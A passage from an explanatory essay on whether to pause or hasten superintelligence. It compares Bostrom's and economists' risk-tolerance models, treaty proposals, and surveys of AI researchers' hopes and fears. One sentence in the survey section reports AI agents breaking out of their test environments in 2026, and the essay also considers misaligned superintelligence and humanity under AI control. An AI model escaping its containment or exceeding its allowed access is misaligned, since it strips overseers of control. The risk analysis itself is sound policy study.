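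The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* also distinguishes AI tools, which it says "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", from the superintelligence that the signatories want to prohibit. People who agree on little else have signed the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon as another signatory. A reader of *The costs of caution*, an essay on how delay harms patients, similarly argued that people can cure cancer without AGI, so they don't have to choose between racing towards AGI and stopping all work on AI.

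The best evidence for this view is that narrow systems, such as AlphaFold and the electrocardiogram reader in Taiwan, account for much of what AI has done for medicine so far.

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argues in *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a lack of intelligence does. The Center for Humane Technology, which also interviewed her, points out that this weakens the claim that slowing AI lets patients die. If Javorsky is right, people would gain less from superintelligence and should accept less risk to get it. But her argument is also a reason not to expect quick cures from narrow AI, which wouldn't remove those obstacles either.

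Another objection is that the largest medical gains may need general models. Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a decade depends on AI that can do a biologist's whole job, and the possible gene-editing tool found in 2026 came from Claude, a general model. A system built only for medicine would still have many of the abilities that make superintelligence dangerous if it planned research for months and ran laboratories by itself.

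Bostrom doubts that AI just short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people. He thinks a sudden change in death rates around that time would more likely be an increase, for example because of new bioweapons. With a starting risk of 80%, a doubled death rate would shorten the best pause from 6.3 years to 2.6. His point about trials is good, but it also applies to superintelligence, where his models ignore it.

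One critic complained that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance that medicine will slow ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom replied, without giving numbers, that progress against ageing has been slow but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late. Other critics suggested cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope of reviving them. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that current methods already preserve enough for revival, but hardly anyone signs up. He also agreed that if people could somehow become safe both as individuals and as a civilisation, the person-affecting view would favour much slower and more cautious development of AI.

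### Would a pause work?

The worldwide ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would have no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with help from genetically engineered geniuses. Much of their disagreement with Bostrom is about the size of the risk. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 1% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model is 35.5 years, or 97 years with a discount rate of 3%. Someone who shares MIRI's pessimism and cares only about people alive today therefore has good reason to support a ban lasting decades.

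Scher and colleagues describe how such a ban could work. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited training any model with more than 10^24 calculations, a limit some models had already passed by 2025. The coalition would monitor training runs above 10^22. Anyone with more than 16 advanced AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Countries that tried to build superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and, if those failed, stronger action. People could keep using existing AI, and the treaty would make exceptions for safe, specialised systems, which could include medical ones.

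The treaty would also ban some research, which its drafters admit is normally a bad idea. They say the ban is needed because better algorithms cut the computation required for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that pace, in just over four years a training run small enough to avoid monitoring could match the largest one the treaty now allows. The drafters acknowledge that the treaty would also sacrifice some useful AI, impose costs on industry and create powers that governments could abuse.

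Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. If a pause came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse to stop later, when stopping would help more. Work could move to less careful countries, secret projects or the military. Governments might accuse each other of cheating, or build a system of control that made them more totalitarian. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could leap ahead dangerously when the pause ended. The world would also be exposed for longer to dangers that better AI might have reduced.

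One critic replied that many of these describe a failed pause, and that a successful one would also stop progress in chips and algorithms and would end by broad agreement, not on a fixed date. The critic added that governments already control nuclear material without global totalitarianism, and that AI work is already moving into the military. These are good answers if governments can get the pause they want, but Bostrom is concerned that they may get a much worse one.

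In response to fears that a halt could lead to totalitarianism, Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. A halt would give governments time to prevent that.

The worry that a temporary pause would become permanent is harder to answer. Bostrom compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Whoever is in charge might also always be healthy and not very old, and so have personal reasons to wait. Scher and colleagues would lift the ban after researchers had built up years of success in solving alignment problems, among other conditions, but nobody can say when that would be. Even a temporary ban would outlast almost everyone who was 80 when it began if it lasted 30 years.

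Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading company to pause by itself and use its lead to work on safety. This needs no new regulator, and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any lead is only a few months, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the United States could pause alone for about six months before a Chinese company caught up. Six months is long enough for the first 3.6 months of rapid safety progress in Bostrom's two-phase model, but not for the 1.3-year pause that is best in many of his scenarios.

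A longer pause would therefore need cooperation between rivals. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could temporarily suspend large training runs and let inspectors check that their biggest AI data centres were idle. Scher and colleagues agree that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want governments to prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment will be.

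## Does the answer change when wealth and future generations count?

People hope advanced AI will make them much richer as well as extend their lives, and many also care what happens to humanity after they die. Economists have tried to compare wealth, life and extinction in a single calculation. Philosophers disagree about how much people who may never exist should count.

### Growth against extinction

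In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines a planner deciding how long to run a powerful AI to maximise everyone's total welfare. Each year of use raises consumption per person by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. The growth assumption is generous, since American growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up".

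The planner needs a price for a year of life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. A 40-year-old American's remaining 40 years are worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The AI adds 10% to consumption, so the planner runs it. But as people get richer, they put a higher price on a year of life because an extra dollar matters less to them, so the planner eventually stops. With these figures, that happens once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

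The planner stops the AI sooner if extra consumption loses its value faster. Jones describes this with a curvature like that in Bostrom's models, but applies it to consumption instead of years of life. At a curvature of 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. People would have to become 55 times as rich before a year of life was worth ten years of consumption, so the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a 33% chance of extinction. At a curvature of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer, and accepts only a 4% chance of extinction. At a curvature of 3, the planner accepts a 2% chance.

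The limits fall so sharply because welfare has a ceiling when the curvature is above 1. Suppose a person consumes *c* times as much as the average American does today. At a curvature of 2, Jones's formula gives that person 7 − 1/*c* units of welfare a year. That is 6 units at today's average, 6.5 at twice that consumption, and never more than 7. Even unlimited wealth would raise today's welfare by only a sixth, and the planner would have to risk all of that welfare to pursue it.

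The answer also depends on the made-up risk. If it were 2% a year, it would be as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which is more than the AI adds, so the planner would never switch the AI on at any of these curvatures. Poorer people might disagree. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption. For that person, the same 2% risk is as bad as losing 5% of consumption, so it is worth taking.

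### When AI also lowers death rates

Jones's second model adds medicine. The planner now faces a one-time risk of extinction when AI is launched. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. The death rate either stays the same or halves, and halving it raises life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk of extinction the planner would accept.

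| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2, better medicine raises the limit on acceptable extinction risk from about 5% to 29%, while going from fast growth to infinite wealth raises it only to 7%. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", so years of life gained don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year, plus another 1% for the share of people who die each year. Halving deaths cuts the total from 2% to 1.5%, which makes a steady stream of welfare worth a third more. A 25% risk of losing that stream would cancel the gain.

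Medical gains justify nearly all of the acceptable extinction risk here. At a curvature of 2, halving the death rate with no extra growth gives a limit of 26% in Jones's formula. A cure for cancer that added three years to life expectancy would raise the 5% limit for growth alone to only about 6%. But if the death rate fell from 2.5% a year to a young adult's 0.07%, as Bostrom assumes, the limit would be about 72%. Anyone who accepts a large extinction risk for the sake of wealth and health together is therefore relying mostly on a treatment for ageing.

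Lower mortality helps in Jones's equations because he keeps the birth rate fixed, so more people are alive at any time. If people who lived twice as long had correspondingly fewer children, the population would be no larger and the limit would fall back to 5%. The medical argument is most secure on a person-affecting view, in which the planner cares only about people already alive. Their extra years are a gain whatever happens to the birth rate, and the same formula gives the same 29% if births don't count and the discount rate is 1%.

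Jones also points out that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although many people feel that extinction is worse. One reason is that having children hedges against one's own death but not against extinction, a point made in *The Paradox of Doom*.

In Jones's model, a planner who gives the future more weight accepts less risk if AI brings only infinite wealth. The limit then falls from 7% to 3% at a curvature of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

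That 91% depends on the planner having to choose between launching AI now and never having it. If people could launch a safer AI a century later, nearly all future generations would still get the longer lives, and only those who died in the meantime would miss out. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be better while the risk can still fall.

### Why another model accepts almost no risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026; first published in 2025) reaches a far more cautious answer. In its main example, with a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and an AI that raises growth to 30% a year, the planner accepts at most a 0.28% chance of immediate extinction. At a curvature of 2, the limit is about 0.001%.

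At a curvature of 1.5, faster growth hardly raises the limit. Increasing the growth rate from 10% to 40% moves it from 0.18% to 0.30%. At a curvature of 1, where welfare has no ceiling, the limit in the main example would be 45%.

People in the model get no medical benefit from AI. Growiec and Prettner agree that lower mortality would always favour the gamble, but they discuss it as a lower risk of extinction from causes other than AI. They argue that this risk is tiny compared with the danger from AI, and that AI could also raise it, for example by designing pathogens. That is reasonable for asteroids and wars, but it doesn't address disease and old age, which kill close to 1% of the world's people every year.

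Even so, mortality explains only part of the disagreement, because Jones's limit at a curvature of 2 is nearly 5% without any medical gain. The larger difference is in the value of a year of life. Growiec and Prettner set welfare to zero at the consumption a person needs to survive, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. An American who consumes $40,000 a year would need only 85 cents a year to stay alive. At a curvature of 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model.

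Jones's price is much easier to defend because it comes from choices people actually make about risk. If Growiec and Prettner used it, the limit in their main example would rise from 0.28% to about 16%. They are right that growth alone justifies accepting little extinction risk once welfare has a ceiling, but their 0.28% figure deserves little weight.

In their model, a planner with a discount rate of 3% would refuse a 0.3% chance of extinction today but accept the certain extinction of humanity 196 years after launch, because everything after that point makes up only about 0.28% of the future's total discounted value.

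*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people, without examining its incentives to help or harm them. If some misaligned systems left people alone, a planner could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment, but the acceptable risk of extinction would stay the same.

The economists disagree less about how much to spend on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified, even if future generations count for nothing. Growiec and Prettner also conclude that the world spends far too little. So people who disagree about whether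 to launch can still agree to fund more safety research first.

### Why a delay of millions of years could be worth it

Bostrom had planned for his 2026 paper to cover the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might come to exist, but he left that for future work that he says may never get done. His 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* argues that, on this kind of view, reducing existential risk takes priority over developing technology faster.

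The paper begins with an argument for haste, based on Bostrom's estimate that the stars in our local supercluster of galaxies could support about 10^23 people at a time. If people will eventually settle there, each second of delay means losing roughly 10^14 potential lives, more than ten thousand times the number of people now alive. By that standard, the 173,000 people who die each day are a tiny part of the loss from delay.

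But the same enormous future makes survival matter far more than speed. Suppose an advanced civilisation could last a billion equally good years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 10 million of those years on average, and a delay of 10 million years loses about as many. The exact delay that the cut justifies depends on the starting risk. Raising humanity's chance of survival from 99% to 100% justifies a delay of up to 10 million years. Raising it from 50% to 51% justifies almost 20 million, because the delay takes away years only if humanity survives, which happens in about half of cases.

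On this view, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than about one in a billion. In the earlier example, where the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for people alive today was 9.4 years. With a billion years at stake and no other dangers, the best wait would be about 170 years, and the risk at launch would be around 1 in 100 million. Everyone alive today would die before then unless ordinary medicine could stop ageing first.

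### Do possible people count?

Anyone who takes the person-affecting view will reject this conclusion. A couple who decide not to have a child haven't harmed the child they might have had. If the same is true of the 10^23 people who might have lived around distant stars, their absence is no reason to let a living patient die. On this view, a delay of 10 million years would be absurd, though extinction would still be terrible for the living.

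The impersonal view can also lead to what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. If total welfare is all that matters, a vast population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. Growiec and Prettner consider an alternative that values average welfare at each moment, regardless of population size. Filling the galaxies with people would then add no value in itself. But a longer future would still be better than a shorter one, so extinction would remain an enormous loss unless the planner discounted the future.

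Rejecting the impersonal view altogether is also hard. Few people would accept a policy that made everyone alive today slightly happier and left nobody alive in 2150. Someone who gives future people even a small fraction of the weight they give living people could still favour a delay of decades, though not one of millions of years.

### What if something else ends humanity first?

The calculation in *Astronomical Waste* also assumes that humanity can expect a very long future once it has survived AI. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that people who think the world is very dangerous aren't entitled to this assumption.

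His simplest model gives each century the same value and the same risk of extinction. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity would last four more centuries on average. Removing all the risk from this century would add at most the value of one extra century, because the next would be just as dangerous. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 19% would add a twentieth of that, or five years, instead of 10 million.

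Avoiding extinction becomes far more valuable if the danger is temporary, an idea Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% a century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would be worth as much as 16 centuries of human existence. If the later risk fell to 0.01%, the same reduction would be worth 160 centuries. But if the dangerous period lasted 50 centuries, the reduction would be worth only about a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

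Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. People who worry about extinction usually blame new technology, and future technology will be even more powerful. Even safety technology can be dangerous, because a system for deflecting asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it.

His argument is a good reply to multiplying a small cut in risk by a billion years, but it is weaker if we are unsure how dangerous the future will be. If there is even a 5% chance that humanity will be safe for a billion years once it gets through this century, a one-percentage-point cut in this century's risk is worth about 500,000 years on average. The constant-risk model also fits superintelligence less well than nuclear war, because nuclear war could happen in any century, while people may have to survive the launch of superintelligence only once.

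### Would superintelligence make the future safer?

Thorstad does not examine whether AI itself could end the time of perils. Bostrom argues that an aligned superintelligence could help governments avoid war and counter new bioweapons. If so, delaying it has a drawback even for someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival, because something else might destroy humanity first.

If other dangers pose a combined risk of 20% a century and superintelligence would end them for good, the best wait in the earlier example falls from 170 years to about 30, and the risk at launch rises to about 2%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that a risk of a few per cent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also finds that selfish people should accept more risk, so giving them better safety techniques might not always reduce the total risk, because they might launch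 sooner.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a broader case against stopping technological progress. If dangerous technology already exists, stopping leaves people exposed to it. Faster progress can bring protective technology sooner and make societies rich enough to pay more for safety. They find that total risk is usually lowest when technology grows at a rate above zero, and that this rate may be high.

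This is a good reason not to treat stagnation as safe, but it doesn't show that any particular technology is worth launching. Vaccines and detectors for new diseases would also reduce the danger from pandemics, and people may not need superintelligence to build them. Thorstad criticises an earlier version of the argument, by Aschenbrenner, for assuming that societies divide their resources between consumption and safety in the best way. Safety from extinction benefits every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it.

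If superintelligence would bring safety, a permanent ban also looks terrible on the impersonal view. Suppose humanity could expect 400 more years without superintelligence and a billion with it. Even a 99.9% risk of extinction would then be worth taking, because a 0.1% chance of a billion years averages out to a million years. Few people would accept that gamble, and it depends on a billion-year future that nobody can promise. But it shows that the impersonal case for caution depends on being able to launch superintelligence later.

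The table compares the limits. The limits for people alive today come from Bostrom's models. The limits for wealth come from Jones, except the 0.3%, which comes from Growiec and Prettner. The limits for everyone who might ever live use the assumptions in the examples above. "Can wait" means the risk from AI falls by a tenth each year.

| What counts | The choice | Highest risk accepted |
|---|---|---|
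| Years of life for people alive today | Now or never | 97% |
| Years of life for people alive today | Can wait | 19% |
| Wealth, curvature 1 | Now or never | About 35% |
| Wealth, curvature 1.5, very high price on life | Now or never | 0.3% |
| Wealth, curvature 2 | Now or never | 5% |
| Wealth and half the deaths, curvature 2 | Now or never | 29% |
| Everyone who might ever live | Can wait, no other dangers | Almost none |
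| Everyone who might ever live | Can wait, other dangers of 20% a century | 2% |
| Everyone who might ever live | Now or never, other dangers of 20% a century | Almost any |

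## What do AI researchers say about good and bad outcomes?

Most AI researchers expect advanced AI to do more good than harm, but most also see a real chance of disaster. The best-known evidence for this is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues carried out in October 2023 and published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* two years later. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, repeated it in 2024 but has not published the results, so the 2023 answers are the latest available.

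### Hope and worry in the same people

Grace and colleagues tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI conferences and journals. They emailed 18,459 working addresses, offered $50 for about 16 minutes of work, and got answers from 15%.

They asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist one day, defining it as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That goes well beyond AGI, because it includes physical work such as wiring a house. The respondents' combined forecast was an even chance that such machines would be possible by 2047.

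Each person then divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The table shows how 2,704 people answered in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| "Extremely good" | 23% | 10% |
| "On balance good" | 29% | 25% |
| "More or less neutral" | 21% | 20% |
| "On balance bad" | 18% | 15% |
| "Extremely bad" | 9% | 5% |

The questionnaire gave "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of the best outcome and "human extinction" as an example of the worst. The medians don't add up to 100% because each is the middle answer for its own row. The mean for "extremely good" is more than twice the median because a minority of people were very hopeful. On average, respondents gave 52% to the two good outcomes and 27% to the two bad ones.

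Of all respondents, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists also gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Someone can hold both views. For example, a respondent might give 15% to "extremely good", 45% to "on balance good", 20% to "neutral", 13% to "on balance bad" and 7% to "extremely bad". That person thinks a good outcome is three times as likely as a bad one (60% against 20%), and also sees a 7% chance of something like extinction.

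Optimists of this kind made up about a third of everyone who answered. Among respondents who were not optimists, nearly 80% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, which brings the total to 58% of all respondents. Of those who expected more harm than good, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. AI Impacts concluded that "There are few confident optimists or pessimists about advanced AI".

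Bao and colleagues (2025) found a similar mixture in a different survey of 2,352 scientists who work on AI. About 8% of those contacted responded. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, explain that Bao's team sorted people by how they rated AI's risks and benefits. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Only 21% of the scientists were simply positive, and 10% were sceptical. So the typical expert in these surveys takes both the dangers and the benefits seriously.

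### Faster or slower?

Researchers can see both the benefits and the risks of AI and still disagree about how fast it should advance. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 675 of their respondents what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The answers were almost evenly split.

| Preferred rate of AI progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
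| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more respondents wanted faster progress than slower, and three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower". But "current speed" meant the speed of 2023, so someone who chose it might well think the pace in 2026 is too fast.

A later survey found less support for rapid AI development. In mid-2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Four in ten disagreed and 29% agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). The question's wording was more extreme than the earlier survey's, and a person could want somewhat faster progress but still reject "as quickly as possible", so the two surveys may reflect much the same opinions.

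By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. That is well above the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023. Opinion may have shifted because AI agents broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026. But even if nobody had changed their mind, a question about the most advanced systems might get more support for slowing down than one about all AI progress.

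*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, is weaker evidence of what researchers in general think. People sign a petition because they agree with it, and nobody counts those who decline. The signatories asked for the means to slow down together, not for an immediate slowdown.

### Why only 3% call extinction their main worry

The UCL survey seems at first to contradict Grace and colleagues. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. They found that 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 government survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%.

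The researchers also answered an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 replies into about 50 categories. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6%, followed by other misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and lost jobs at 7.1%. Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, named existential risk.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a short article by the UCL team, answers its own title with "Our survey suggests not". This goes too far, because a researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of destroying humanity could still say she worries most about fake videos, since she already sees them every day.

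Grace's respondents show this pattern. When her team asked how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years, 86% said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked only seventh by the number of people who felt extreme concern. Yet people from the same sample gave outcomes as bad as extinction a median probability of 5%. If Grace's team had asked for a single main worry, they might well have got a figure as low as UCL's.

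The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the UCL team sorted the replies, because they counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%) and the disempowerment of humanity (1.0%) separately. One person in the alignment category was afraid of "Making increasingly high-stakes decisions using AI" without knowing whether it served human interests. The three categories add up to as much as 8.4%, though some replies may be counted twice because the team could put each one in up to three categories. Malicious use could also include someone using AI to design a pandemic. On the broader count, the dangers that people like Bostrom and Amodei discuss would be among researchers' most common main worries, though only a small minority of researchers would hold them.

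The 87% combines people who think the benefits are greater with people who think risks and benefits are about equal, so it doesn't mean 87% are optimists. The question was also about AI in general, while Grace's respondents had to imagine machines that outperform people at everything. Someone could approve of today's AI, which reads mammograms and predicts protein shapes, and still fear what comes later.

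The two surveys are broadly consistent. Most researchers view AI positively on balance, worry day to day about how people will misuse it, and put a small but significant probability on catastrophe. Only that probability bears directly on how much risk to take for a cure, and UCL didn't ask respondents to estimate it.

### How wording changes the numbers

To see how much wording mattered, Grace and colleagues also asked each person one of three direct questions about extinction, chosen at random. The table below shows the results. The condition in the middle row is part of the question, and all three questions counted "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity along with extinction.

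| What people estimated | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause it | 5% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The first two answers are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But the people who got the second question gave a higher median and a higher mean (19.4% compared with 16.2%). Describing how a disaster might happen probably makes it easier to imagine, so it seems more likely. Adding a limit of 100 years left the median at 5%.

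The averages also vary with the question format. When people divided 100% among five outcomes, they gave "extremely bad" an average of 9%. When the team asked only for the chance of extinction or disempowerment, the average was 16.2%. The two questions don't cover exactly the same events, but the format may explain much of the gap. People asked about only one frightening possibility may forget how much probability they would give to everything else.

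This difference would change the launch date under Bostrom's timing model. With today's death rate and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, people should launch once the risk is down to about 6%. A planner who started from the median of 5% would launch at once, while one who started from 9% would wait about three years and one who started from 16.2% would wait nearly nine. The same group of researchers could therefore seem to support three different policies, depending on the wording and on whether the planner used the median or the mean.

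Questions about dates produced even larger differences. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being possible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability that it would be possible by certain years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. When the team asked about machines able to do every occupation instead of every task, the date moved from 2047 to 2116. An occupation is more or less a set of tasks, so the dates should have been close. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap of nearly 70 years.

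A more serious possibility is that people who aren't used to small probabilities write "5%" when they mean "very unlikely". In an earlier study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave estimates of AI's existential risk nearly a million times lower after they saw examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, Grace argues that someone who meant one in a million would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number. This is a good reply for people who work with statistics all day, but a list of unlikely events might still have lowered their answers somewhat, and nobody has tried it on them.

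It is also unclear what catastrophe respondents had in mind. Grace acknowledges that some mentioned outcomes other than extinction, and that literal extinction may account for only a small part of their estimates. The distinction matters for medicine because people who survived under an AI's control might still get the cures. Newspapers that report a "5% chance of extinction" do not separate extinction from these other outcomes.

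### Who answers and who pays?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 survey was biased towards alarm. For example, people who already worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. With a response rate of 15%, a modest difference in willingness could change the results.

Grace's team tried to limit this. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team also paid participants, which gave people without strong opinions a reason to respond. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, so few can have quit in annoyance when extinction came up. Only about 10% said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than people, which limits how many committed campaigners the sample could contain.

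The best evidence against this kind of bias comes from people who had at most discussed the subject a few times. They also gave a median of 5%, and they had no obvious reason to take a survey in order to spread alarm. However, the paper's figures for people who had thought about it more are inconsistent. In one table, 71% of them gave more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome, which would put their median above 10%, but another table lists their median as 5%.

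The team also looked up a sample of people who hadn't replied. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. But industry researchers and academics gave the same median estimate for extremely bad outcomes, and citations made little difference. People who had studied in Asia replied less often but gave a higher median risk of extinction, 10% instead of 5%, so more replies from them would probably have raised the overall estimate.

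The views of the 85% who didn't reply are still unknown. If all of them considered the risk negligible, only about 9% of everyone invited would put it at 5% or more. The checks make that extreme case very unlikely, but the claim that a majority of AI researchers see a risk of at least 5% depends on those who didn't reply being fairly similar to those who did.

The UCL survey has a bigger problem of this kind. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 people, 4.3% of those invited. They offered no payment and acknowledge that people who want to answer such questions are unlikely to represent the whole field. Grace criticises them for leaving out about a fifth of the completed surveys. O'Donovan's team say they kept only people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form, which is a proper reason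 but doesn't make the remaining sample more representative.

People who already work on the danger give much higher estimates. In a February 2026 survey, 59 leaders and thinkers from the AI safety and existential-risk communities gave a median estimate of 25%. These people know the arguments best, but many of them chose their careers because they found the arguments convincing. Their figure helps explain why they want drastic action, but it is much less useful as a neutral estimate. People whose income depends on building AI have the opposite bias, and the UCL team found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say the public worries too much.

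Critics also point to the 2023 survey's sponsors, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund people who work on AI risk. O'Donovan and colleagues describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk. Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the funding, around $100,000, went to respondents to reduce bias.

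That defence of how the team collected the answers is fair, and anyone can check their work because they have published the questions and the anonymised data. A sponsor's interests more often affect which questions a survey includes. Grace's team asked about extinction in four ways and never about curing cancer or ageing. The UCL team study how science and society affect each other, and asked about bias, copyright and public participation. Neither team chose its questions dishonestly, but newspapers had a figure for extinction to report and none for cures partly because of who wrote the questionnaire.

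A deeper objection, from O'Donovan and colleagues, is that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Grace answers that governments already rely on guesses about the future whenever they decide whether to regulate a technology, so it is better to have the guesses in the open. The survey also disproves the earlier claim that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. Both are good points. A 5% median strongly supports the view that the worry is widespread among researchers, but it is weak evidence that the true risk is near 5%.

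### How opinions have changed

Researchers have given roughly similar answers for more than a decade. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts in 2012 and 2013 what would follow if machines became as capable as people and then surpassed them. The experts put the chance of a "bad" or "extremely bad" result for humanity at about one in three. In 2023, the average probabilities researchers gave for those two outcomes added up to 27%.

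The table shows later surveys of AI researchers that used the same five outcomes. It omits the 2016 response rate, which was somewhat higher than the 2023 rate.

| Year of survey | Response rate | Median for "extremely good" | Median for "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 20% | 5% |
| 2019 | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| 2022 | 17% | 10% | 5% |
| 2023 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Grace led all of these surveys except the 2019 one, which Zhang and colleagues ran with 524 people who had published at two leading conferences. The clearest change is that the median chance given to an extremely good outcome halved between 2016 and 2022. The risk estimates show no steady trend. The average chance given to an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, although by then ChatGPT had come out and hundreds of experts had signed the statement on extinction. The larger sample in 2023 probably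 doesn't explain the fall, because that year's respondents from the two conferences covered in 2022 answered much like everyone else.

The share of researchers who wanted society to give safety work more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023. This is perhaps the nearest thing to a consensus in these surveys, and people can support more safety work whether they think the chance of disaster is 1% or 30%.

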